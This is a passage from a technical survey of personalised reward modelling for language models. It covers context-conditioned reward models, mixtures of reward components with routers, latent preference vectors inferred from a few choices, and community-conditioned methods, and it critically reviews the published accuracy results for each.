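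The approach is worth pursuing only if models can judge replies well once they know the context, and in 2024 few datasets could test that. In the earlier dataset that Pitis and colleagues examined, the same reply usually won with or without the context. They built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset (RPR), in which every pair of replies comes with two contexts that reverse the preference, so a model that ignores the context gets about 50% right. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses vitamin C and the topping's origins in Canada in the 1960s, and it wins if the criterion is nutritional facts and history. The other discusses sales and supply chains, and it wins if the criterion is the effect on the food industry. A second version replaces the criteria with scenarios, in this case a project for a nutrition class and a national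 business studies competition.

The researchers fine-tuned a reward model with seven billion parameters, partly on RPR's training set, and compared it with larger models of the time.

| Model | RPR, criteria | RPR, scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned reward model (7B) | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.787 |
| The same model before tuning | 0.867 | 0.749 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.925 | 0.811 | 0.687 |
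| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.901 | 0.748 | 0.640 |

The 0.985 comes from questions built in the same way as the training data. On Multifaceted Bench, which another team built, the tuned model scored lower, at 0.787, but still led. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR data under instructions meant to keep the right answer clear, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this made the judgements rather easy. People agreed with the labels on 97% of 100 sampled criteria questions and 95% of 100 scenario questions.

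Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts that should override a model's usual idea of a good reply. They added two instructions to Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' choices, and to the synthetic Preference Bench. The "nonsense" instruction was to rate replies randomly, so a model that followed it would agree with the original preferences half the time. The tuned model's agreement rate was 0.535 on Chatbot Arena and 0.542 on Preference Bench, compared with 0.667 and 0.808 before tuning and 0.498 and 0.493 for GPT-4 Turbo. The "negative" instruction was to rate poor replies higher, so agreement should fall well below half. The tuned model's rate was 0.293 on Preference Bench, but on Chatbot Arena it still agreed with the original choices about half the time (0.518), compared with 0.393 for GPT-4 Turbo.

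On Chatbot Arena, the tuned model predicted 77.2% of users' choices without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two replies. With a context that GPT-4 wrote after seeing which reply the user had picked, it predicted 90.9%. Part of that jump is leakage, because a context written in hindsight can reveal the user's choice. Still, guessing the context seems to have been a larger source of error than predicting the choice once the context was known.

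A context can also describe a person and apply to every prompt. Pitis and colleagues generated five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between replies as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from a few of those choices, and the tuned model used it to predict the user's other choices. Accuracy averaged 0.528 with no profile, 0.637 with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 0.696 from 8 and 0.762 from 32. It was 0.803 with the true profile, so a profile inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile did. However, the same model made the choices and inferred the profiles, and a user invented in a paragraph is probably more consistent than a real one. None of the five users was like Ruth, who wants opposite things for different recipients.

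### Several reward components and a router

Writing out a context for every comparison is expensive. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead trained several reward components on ordinary comparisons and brought in context afterwards. Their model predicts choices by

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = Σ w_k(x) σ( r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂) )

Each component k has its own score r_k. A small network called a router uses the prompt to set the weights w_k, which add up to 1.

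Shen and colleagues prove that when subgroups disagree, a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error, with a lower bound that rises with the disagreement. A mixture of two components can reproduce all three win rates among the replies a, b and c, which no single score can do. One component, with a weight of 0.6, ranks a over b over c, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks b over c over a. But the mixture still gives reply a only a 60% chance of beating b, and a more specific prediction for a particular person or message requires a router that can identify which component applies.

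In MiCRo's second stage, the researchers add a statement of what the user wants to the prompt and retrain only the router, using 50 labelled examples for each attribute, such as humour or factual accuracy. For each example, the procedure multiplies each component's weight by e^(−L/τ), where L is the component's error on that example and τ controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Components that predicted the choice well gain weight, and the router learns to reproduce the new weights from the prompt.

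On RPR, MiCRo reached an average accuracy of 0.822, against 0.659 for a single reward model trained on the same comparisons. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, MiCRo scored 0.783 and the single reward model 0.763. MiCRo's lead on RPR was far smaller when both models were trained on preference-700K, a much larger collection of comparisons (0.811 against 0.800). Shen and colleagues note that their tests rely on explicitly stated criteria and partly synthetic data, whereas real users often leave their intentions implicit.

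In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined what such components learn. They trained MiCRo and similar models on questions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without revealing the categories. They then measured how evenly the router spread its weight, on a scale where 1 means equal weight for every component. MiCRo scored 1.000, so its router was hardly routing. One likely cause is that MiCRo's training rewards even weights to stop one component from taking over. Shen and colleagues had given examples of RPR prompts that activated different components, so the problem may vary with the data.

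Wang, Mu and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the training objective. They rewarded the router for concentrating each prompt's weight on a few components and for using all the components across the dataset, and they penalised components whose judgements were correlated. The evenness score fell to 0.157. Of the 50 prompts on which each component had the most weight, 84.8% belonged to that component's main category, compared with 50.3% for MiCRo. Overall accuracy dropped from 72.6% to 70.2%.

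The model was easier to adapt because its components were more clearly specialised. After training on preference-700K, the researchers froze the components and adjusted the router with 50 examples of one RPR attribute at a time. The new model's average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while MiCRo's rose by 9.4 points to 53.3%. Shen and colleagues report a much higher 81.1% for MiCRo with the same training data, presumably because they stated the criterion in the prompt. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, the new model gained only 2.5 points, though MiCRo lost 0.9.

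The readable components correspond to kinds of request, such as competition mathematics, summarising a text, or advice about personal, professional or academic problems. Ruth's two refusals would probably both go to the advice component. A router that reads only the prompt can learn differences between situations that show in the text, but it cannot tell Ruth from Karim, and it can tell Ruth's mother from her manager only if she mentions them.

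*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, sets its weights from recorded facts about the context. Its stated purpose is to avoid averaging judgements from many cultures into a rule that none of them holds. So far its validation uses a synthetic population with known preferences.

### Whether reward models use the context they are given

Developers can now supply context in several forms. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes reward models that take a principle written in plain language. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes example choices based on the same criterion. Many developers also use a general language model as a judge and give it a rubric, or list of criteria. All of these methods depend on the model following the context it is given, and tests from 2026 suggest that models often fail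 to do so.

A simple way to check whether a judge uses context is to reverse the context and see whether the verdict reverses too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports this test on 1,000 health conversations, keeping the replies fixed. The judge's verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for replies written by the model Gemma and 32.2% for replies written by LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria that served as context. The researchers inspected these criteria by hand, but some verdicts may have failed to reverse because the criteria weren't really reversed.

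In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a list of a user's earlier comparisons, then swapped the labels so that every reply the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The new history describes someone with the opposite tastes, but the models changed only 14% of their initially correct predictions. The history did have some effect. On one dataset, adding it raised a model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked, instead of learning which replies the user preferred.

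Their alternative adjusts a small set of the model's weights for each user, towards the replies the user chose and away from those the user rejected. Reversing the labels reverses the adjustment, which changed the model's predictions in 78% of cases. Accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75%. The models had at most about a billion parameters and the users were synthetic, so the 14% is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

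*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from real users, along with criteria for what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model chose the right reply 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. Adding the user's past posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above what it was without the posts. Gemini-3-Flash, a larger model, chose correctly between 97.8% and 99.1% of the time when it was given the true criteria.

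In the terms of Pitis and colleagues' bound, prediction error was close to zero and nearly all the remaining difficulty was in inference. That seems to contradict the health test, where judges ignored reversed criteria, but the difference may come from the criteria themselves. Ma and colleagues used replies written to fit or miss the criteria, and the criteria partly overlapped with general good sense, which is why models without profiles did well above chance. Under a reversed health criterion, a judge has to reward something it would normally mark down, as it did under the negative instruction of 2024. Stated context may work well when it adds detail to a model's usual standard and badly when it contradicts that standard. If so, a context-aware reward model is most likely to fail users with unusual preferences.

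The same habit shows when the context is incomplete. A rubric may include both safety and brevity without ranking them, so it can't settle a choice between a safer reply and a shorter one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every case the rubric did decide. In 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted and the correct response was to defer, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer who sees only the verdict can't tell that the judge applied its own priority.

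Extra context does not always help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges an explanation of the user's request. The explanation consistently helped with a set of novel prompts but had no significant effect on a set of multilingual ones.

A reward model can also respond to context in the wrong direction. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) describes three reward models that scored identical replies under different descriptions of the user. The descriptions accounted for 7% to 30% of the variation in scores, but their effect differed between models. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised the scores from one model and lowered those from the other two. The researchers treat any such change as a fault because they hold that a reply's quality should not depend on who is asking. That principle is too strong if a nurse and a patient need different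 answers to the same question. But the result is still a problem for personalised reward models, because the three sets of scores can't all reflect what a distressed person needs, and the scores alone don't show which one does.

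## Inferring one person's preferences from a few choices

Developers can show someone a few pairs of replies, record which ones they pick, and infer a latent preference vector, a short list of numbers that adjusts the reward model to that person. Choices are useful because few users can say how much warmth they would give up for directness. These methods mainly address variation between people. They work well on simulated users, but the gains on real users have so far been small or absent.

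### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed the method that later work usually takes as its point of comparison. It has four steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
2. A small network called the encoder reads the embeddings of a few pairs that one person has judged, together with the person's choices. For each number in the vector z, it outputs a mean and a spread, so the result is a range of plausible vectors.
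3. The program draws one z from that range.
4. The reward model takes z and the embedding of a new reply and outputs a score, r(x, y, z), which goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

Nobody knows a person's true z, so the developer can't train the encoder on correct answers. The encoder and the reward model instead train together to maximise

E[ log P(the person's choices | z) ] − β · KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

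Here q(z) is the distribution the encoder outputs for this person, and p(z) is a starting distribution shared by everyone. The first term is higher when z makes the person's recorded choices more probable. The KL divergence measures how far q(z) is from p(z), and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each person a precise but arbitrary code that doesn't help the reward model predict a new person's choices.

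Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users agree on the best and worst animal but disagree about the two in between. The other tests use UltraFeedback, a collection of replies rated on several qualities. Each simulated user in these tests cares about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly by reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model.

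| Test | Single score | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

Distributional preference learning does badly here because it learns that people disagree but not which side a given user is on. The new method still did better when the researchers reversed a quarter of each user's answers. In simulated robot tasks, asking the questions expected to reveal the most about z halved the number needed for the same performance. However, the UltraFeedback users answered questions from a fixed survey set, and learning from those answers is easier than learning from whatever comes up in conversation.

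The method's best-known failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs roughly p(z) for everyone and the reward model learns to ignore z. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, attribute it partly to having too few choices per person, which leaves the penalty larger than the gain in prediction. Suppose z is a single number, p(z) is a standard normal distribution and β is 1. Describing someone by a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 then incurs a penalty of 0.82. If knowing z moves the model's prediction from 50% to a correct 65%, each recorded choice adds about 0.046 to the first term on average, so it takes about 18 choices to offset the penalty. With fewer choices, training favours a vaguer description or none at all.

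Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a way to check for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices to create a fictitious user with the opposite tastes. A working encoder placed the two users at mirror-image positions with the same spread. Kim and Kim built a new training method on this pattern. In later tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who used small language models and two simulated UltraFeedback users, the method reached at most 52.7%, little better than the roughly 50% for variational preference learning. Both were far below the original 74.8%. The two sets of tests used different language models, so the cause is unclear, but the original result seems fragile.

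### Shared directions and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, dropped the encoder. In their low-rank reward model, everyone shares a few reward functions, and people differ only in how much weight they give to each:

r_u(x, y) = w₁ R₁(x, y) + w₂ R₂(x, y) + … 

The weights for person u can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose one function scores directness and the other warmth. Ruth's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Karim's are (0.2, 0.8). The short refusal to the manager is one point more direct than the long one and one point less warm, a difference of (1, −1). For Ruth, the short refusal scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 higher, so the model predicts a 65% chance that she chooses it. For Karim, it scores 0.6 lower, and the predicted chance is 35%.

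During training, the model learns the shared functions and everyone's weights together, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights. With two functions, this means learning just one free number, so a few choices may be enough. The learned functions have no names such as "directness", so the developer has to work out afterwards what they measure.

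Bose and colleagues reported large gains for LoRe, including on PRISM, the public dataset of real users' ratings, where it predicted 71.0% of choices by people who were not in the training data, against 61.0% for a single reward model. But the 71.0% figure is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a programming-language list, so a reward model could identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets and quotation marks. When they fixed this, accuracy in their own runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they started from. They report that, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the bug had affected the published numbers.

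*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also reports no advantage for LoRe on PRISM, where LoRe scored 60.0% and a single reward model scored 60.1%. On the most diverse simulated users in PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues found that LoRe scored about seven points higher than a single reward model, while Lee and colleagues found that it scored slightly lower.

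### Whether real choices contain a personal signal

A personalised reward model can beat a standard one without learning anything about individuals, simply because it fits what everyone in the new data has in common. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate the two effects. It splits each person's weights into a part shared by the population and a personal deviation:

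w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so any resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes. Unlike LoRe's weights, these weights can be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises.

The method was about three percentage points more accurate than the original reward model's 64.0% on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of real comparisons with a median of 225 per person. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for people with more than 200 comparisons, and when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the deviations small.

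They also fitted the shared part on 140 people and tried to adapt it to 60 new people. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices. Adding a personal deviation learned from 5 comparisons lowered this to 65.4%. With 50 comparisons it was 66.1%, still below the shared part alone. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

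This could mean that the method is bad at finding personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on preferences they had created. They first simulated 60 people with different mixtures of likes and dislikes. A single direction shared by everyone predicted 52% of these people's choices, while a separate direction for each person predicted 91%. The researchers then added an artificial disagreement to PRISM's embeddings, with one group favouring a feature and the other opposing it. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

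The method can therefore find strong, simple disagreements in this amount of data, but the planted signal was half the size of a typical difference between two replies. Weaker preferences could still be present, and so could preferences that don't follow one direction in the embeddings. The embeddings also came from a reward model trained to score a reply the same for everyone, which may have discarded some of what people disagree about. Still, the result fits what PRISM's users said about their choices, since they mentioned helpfulness far more often than values. If most choices depend on which answer is better written or more useful, a direction shared across people will predict most of what is predictable.

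The preferences people share also differ from one dataset to another. The shared direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the original reward model did, while the direction learned from Community Alignment predicted 70.5%.

Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable result by keeping track of uncertainty. Their encoder represents each person as a distribution and derives the weights from its distance to a set of shared distributions, one per reward function. The model also becomes less confident when the functions that matter to a person disagree about a pair of replies. If m is the weighted average lead and s² is the weighted variance of the leads around it, the predicted probability is

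σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

For Ruth's refusal to the manager, m is 0.6 and s² is 0.64, so her predicted chance of choosing the short version falls from 65% to 63%.

On PRISM this method predicted 61.8% of choices, against 60.1% for a single reward model. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On these data, the individual weights helped only in combination with the uncertainty-adjusted formula. When the researchers replaced that formula with the ordinary one, accuracy dropped to 58.2%, below the single reward model.

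### Learning directly from past choices

Instead of compressing someone's history into a vector, a developer can put the past comparisons in the prompt. Reward models make poor use of them there, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues found when they reversed the labels. Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, writes each past choice into several of the model's layers. If W is the table of weights that it adjusts in one of these layers, the update is

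W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers the layer computes for the chosen and the rejected reply, v is a direction linked to high scores, and η sets the size of the step. In a simplified model with one such layer, this changes a new reply's score in proportion to (k⁺ − k⁻)·k, where k represents the new reply. A reply gains if it resembles what the person chose more than what the person rejected.

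Reversing the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which exactly reverses the change in score, but the final prediction doesn't always flip because the shared part of the score stays the same. With two simulated UltraFeedback users, the method was 22 points more accurate than putting past choices in the prompt. With four users, the lead was only three to five points.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that past choices are not enough when a person differs from everyone in the training data. They analyse a simple one-layer model that multiplies each of the person's choices by the differences between the replies, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule to estimate the person's preferences. If the replies always differ by one unit on a single feature, the averages are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96 for people whose preference on that feature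 has strength 1, 2 and 4. No fixed multiplier turns these averages back into 1, 2 and 4, and with several features the model can misjudge how someone trades one against another.

Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary choices "fundamentally impossible", but their proof shows only that it is impossible with a fixed linear rule. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the new person's choices, as LoRe does when it fits weights, recovers the preference strengths given enough varied comparisons. Adaptation is still a practical problem for models that learn to adapt from examples. In a simulation, a GPT-2 model correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for people unlike them.

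Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Under a standard psychological model of decision time,

score gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Adding response times raised the accuracy for unfamiliar people in the simulation from 69.4% to 87.5%. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, it raised accuracy for new participants from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 past choices. The formula needs averages, though, and the theory gets them by pooling several people who share exactly the same preferences. Response times for chatbot replies would also depend on how long the replies take to read.

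### Whether a component stands for a social group

It is tempting to read the components of these models as kinds of people, with one reward function for those who like directness and another for those who like warmth. The choices alone don't support that reading, because different sets of components can make identical predictions. If D is directness and W is warmth, Ruth's score is

0.8D + 0.2W = 0.5(D + W) + 0.3(D − W)

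and Karim's is 0.5(D + W) − 0.3(D − W). The left side suggests a direct type and a warm type. The right side suggests one value that Ruth and Karim share equally and one issue on which they are opposed. Every predicted choice is the same. Eldagla and colleagues prove this in general for their method: any invertible remixing of the components, with a matching change in the weights, leaves the fit unchanged. They therefore interpret only the combined directions for the population and for each person.

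LoRe rules out the right-hand version by forbidding negative weights, but a different pair of functions can give the same predictions with only positive weights. For example, the functions could be 0.9D + 0.1W and 0.1D + 0.9W, with weights of (0.875, 0.125) for Ruth and (0.125, 0.875) for Karim.

Naming a direction is also unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of the same six concepts, then used each model's examples to find a direction for each concept in the embeddings. The two directions for creativity were nearly identical (cosine 0.95, where 1 means identical), but the cosine for repetition was −0.25, so whether a component seemed to favour or oppose repetition could depend on which model had written the examples.

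Clusters of users are weak evidence too. Poddar and colleagues found that users' vectors formed clusters matching user types, but the researchers had created exactly two types. Koo, Kim and colleagues also show well-separated clusters, but their training method assigns each participant to a cluster and pulls the participant's vector towards that cluster's centre. To claim that a component represents older users, for example, a developer would have to compare the vectors with people's recorded ages, ideally for people whose data was not used to fit the model. Even a correlation would not show that most older users share the preference.

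### One vector for all of a person's situations

A vector that stays the same wherever Ruth writes can still give her one fixed set of values, depending on what the prompts reveal. If they don't mention the recipient, her choices for her manager and her mother cancel out, just as they would in a separate reward model for each person. The best-fitting weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the model gives each refusal a 50% chance.

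If the prompts do name the recipient, a fixed vector can work, because the shared functions R(x, y) also depend on the prompt. One function could favour short refusals to managers and long ones to mothers, and another could favour the opposite. Weights of (1, 0) for Ruth and (0, 1) for Karim would then predict all four of their choices. But the model can learn such functions only if enough people in the training data show these patterns. More choices from a new user don't help if the user's pattern isn't a mixture of patterns the model has already learned.

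Tracking uncertainty doesn't necessarily expose the problem. The encoder of Lee and colleagues turns each past choice into a separate normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then combines them by

variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²), mean = variance × Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²)

Combining two choices with means of 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation would be the same if both means were 1, so Ruth's contradictory choices would make the model more confident that she is in the middle. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to each query's context, and to changes over time, for future work.

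Preference-aligned test-time training may be more flexible, since its internal representation of a reply also reflects the prompt. For example, Ruth's past messages to her mother could count for more when she writes to her mother again. But the simulated users in its tests apply the same standard to every question, so we can't tell from the results whether this happens.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses preferences that change with the situation, such as wanting short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. For each new query, the model reads the person's history and writes a description of what that person probably wants in the situation, followed by a weighted list of scoring criteria. It can repeat this several times, average the scores, and add scores based on similar users to reduce noise. The method improved accuracy on benchmarks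 for personalised reward models by 2.31% on average, and the repeated scoring added about 3%. These gains in overall accuracy could come from better criteria in general, so they don't show whether the criteria change in the right way when the same person's situation changes.

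## Models conditioned on communities, and juries of reward models

A developer who can't learn much from one person's few choices can pool the choices of many people. Ruth and Karim's colleagues probably share some norms about how to turn down a request at work. Hundreds of their choices would show those norms much more reliably than five of Ruth's choices would show her own preferences. But Ruth and Karim want to refuse the same manager in opposite ways, and a model conditioned only on their office will give them the same draft.

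Some methods tell the model which group it is serving, despite this drawback. Others keep many people's preferences separate and combine them only when the system chooses a reply.

### Naming the community

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) took their groups from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, whose members vote comments up or down. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. In each pair, the preferred comment got at least twice as many upvotes as the other, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them.

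The researchers put the subreddit's name in front of each post, fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on the preferred comments, and then applied direct preference optimization to the pairs. They also trained separate reward models to measure how much the name helps predict the votes. The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-4 expected one reply to get more upvotes in the subreddit than another.

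| Theme | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | Named model beats unnamed model | Random name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Human raters also favoured the named model, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. For r/Conservative, the margin was 50.6% to 27.6%. However, only 58% of the raters had ever used the subreddit they were judging, and the raters were predicting its votes instead of giving their own preferences.

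A subreddit's name gives information about both its members and the situation. Members of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule. Someone who reads both may well vote differently in each, so one person's preferences may vary with the situation. The data can't separate the effect of the situation from differences between members, because each pair of comments has votes from only one subreddit. The name helped more when a classifier was less able to predict the subreddit from the post, as one would expect if the name supplies context that the prompt lacks.

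### Retrieving a group's past judgements

A developer can put examples of a group's judgements in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Developers usually retrieve the examples most similar to the new request. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that similarity isn't enough, because two groups can both value accuracy and respect but disagree about which matters more. Their system also retrieves examples that show what a group cares about.

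It draws on a scenario bank, in which each scenario has a prompt, five kinds of response, and ratings from 1 to 5 by individual members of the group. Two measures describe a scenario:

- Stability is high when members agree. For each response, the system takes the variance of the members' ratings, then averages over the responses and puts a minus sign in front.
- Contrast is high when members care which response they get. For each member, the system takes the variance of the ratings across the five responses, then averages over the members.

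Suppose two members both rate the five responses 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. Stability is 0, its maximum, and contrast is 3.84. If both rate every response 3, stability is still 0, but contrast is also 0 because neither member prefers any response. If one rates them 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and the other 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, contrast is again 3.84, but stability falls to −4. The system combines stability, contrast and similarity, using weights fitted to predict how closely a scenario's ratings will match the group's ratings for a new prompt.

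The researchers recruited 544 Americans to build and tune the bank, in four groups defined by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Another 120 people took part in the final test. A third of them rated replies meant for everyone, and the rest rated replies tailored to their group. The table shows the difference between each group's ratings of the tailored replies and its ratings of GPT-4o's ordinary replies, on a five-point scale.

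| Group | Retrieval by similarity | Retrieval with stability and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Choosing examples from Republicans by similarity alone made the replies worse for Republicans. With the new measures, scores on a five-point scale rose by 0.16 for both Republican groups (p = 0.051 and 0.044) and fell by 0.08 for non-religious Democrats. No system was significantly better across all groups, and the gains nearly vanished with a smaller model. These effects are small, and I would not put much weight on a p-value of 0.044 when testing four groups.

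The design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each scenario, which is very few for estimating how much a group agrees. Where the stability measure does work, it favours scenarios on which the group agrees, so the model represents Republicans, for example, as more united than they are.

### Groups found in choices, and groups found in text

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, derive the groups from people's choices instead of choosing them in advance, as the researchers did with party and religion. They assume that people in a society agree on what each value means in practice but differ in how much weight they give it. As in LoRe, an option's score is a weighted sum of shared functions, but here each function measures how well the option serves one named value, and the weights belong to a group instead of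 a person. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits the weights, and repeats.

The test used 388 Swiss train travellers who had each made nine choices between two routes. The three values were time, cost and comfort, with comfort defined by how often trains ran and how few changes a route needed. One set of weights for everybody predicted 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. Three sets predicted 84.5%:

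- About 262 travellers put nearly all the weight on comfort.
- About 88 put most of it on time. Their average income was about 10% above the overall average, and 23% were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers.
- About 38 put most of it on cost. In this group 16% were on shopping trips, twice the overall share.

Some of the improvement is automatic, because the method assigns each traveller to the group that fits best. The researchers' criterion, which rewards groups for being distinct as well as accurate, favoured two groups, but two predicted only 81.5% of choices, and the researchers preferred three. The comfort weights are also doubtful, because in 28% of comparisons neither route clearly met the definition of more comfortable, and the algorithm could label either one that way.

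A traveller who values speed on a business trip may value a low fare when going shopping. Each person answered for only one kind of trip, so apparent differences between groups of people may partly be differences between kinds of trip.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, start from text instead of choices. A language model has read a great deal by and about Nigerians or Republicans, and their method tries to extract a profile of the group without asking any of its members. It works in three steps:

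1. The researchers pick a group and write claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'".
2. A search program labels every claim true or false, changing labels until each one is as predictable as possible from the others, according to a model that has only learned to predict text. If a group favours more government action on inequality, for example, the model may find support for higher taxes more likely.
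3. A chat model reads the labelled claims as examples and answers new questions on the group's behalf.

On GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 13 countries, the chat model matched a country's most common answer 63.9% of the time without examples, 71.7% with the inferred labels, and 71.2% with labels from real survey data. On questions about American politics, the figures were 69.5%, 81.9% and 81.0%.

The researchers attribute this to the labels' coherence. As a control, they scrambled the labels to make them less coherent while keeping the same number correct, and report that accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. Their results for the separate parts of GlobalOpinionQA imply a smaller drop of 4.7 points.

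The gains were uneven, with no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents and worse answers for Brazil. Giving the model four real answers from Nigerian survey data, on the questions where it was least certain, raised its accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points to 70%. Four answers to randomly chosen questions raised it only to 42%. A jump as large as the first is hard to trust on its own, particularly because these experiments used one fixed random seed.

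In the surveys, the target is always the answer that most members of the group chose. A question that splits Republicans 55 to 45 therefore counts the same as one that splits them 95 to 5, and the profile omits the answer that the 45% gave.

### How much membership says about a member

All four methods face the objection that group membership is a weak guide to what a member wants. How weak it is depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose a model gives each of two equally large communities either short or long refusals. If 70% of one community prefers short refusals and 70% of the other prefers long ones, a model conditioned on community can satisfy 70% of people, compared with 50% if everyone gets the same length. If the shares are 55%, conditioning on community adds only five percentage points.

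Evidence from Reddit is mixed on whether conditioning a model on a community helps. Replies written for the right community beat replies written for a random one in every theme, yet giving a reward model the community's name raised its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. One likely reason is that both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so their authors already write the way the community expects. The name matters more to a model that has to write a comment from scratch.

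But both results concern a community's total vote. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community's preferences as uniform because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes. Their data can show that r/Conservative as a whole prefers a certain reply, but not how many of its members do.

Researchers have found a lot of variation within groups. Yao and colleagues found that the value profiles of subgroups within a culture differed almost as much as those of whole cultures. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, though they don't test this themselves. The fact that predictions for Independents didn't improve is also consistent with this, since people who belong to neither party can hold a wide range of views.

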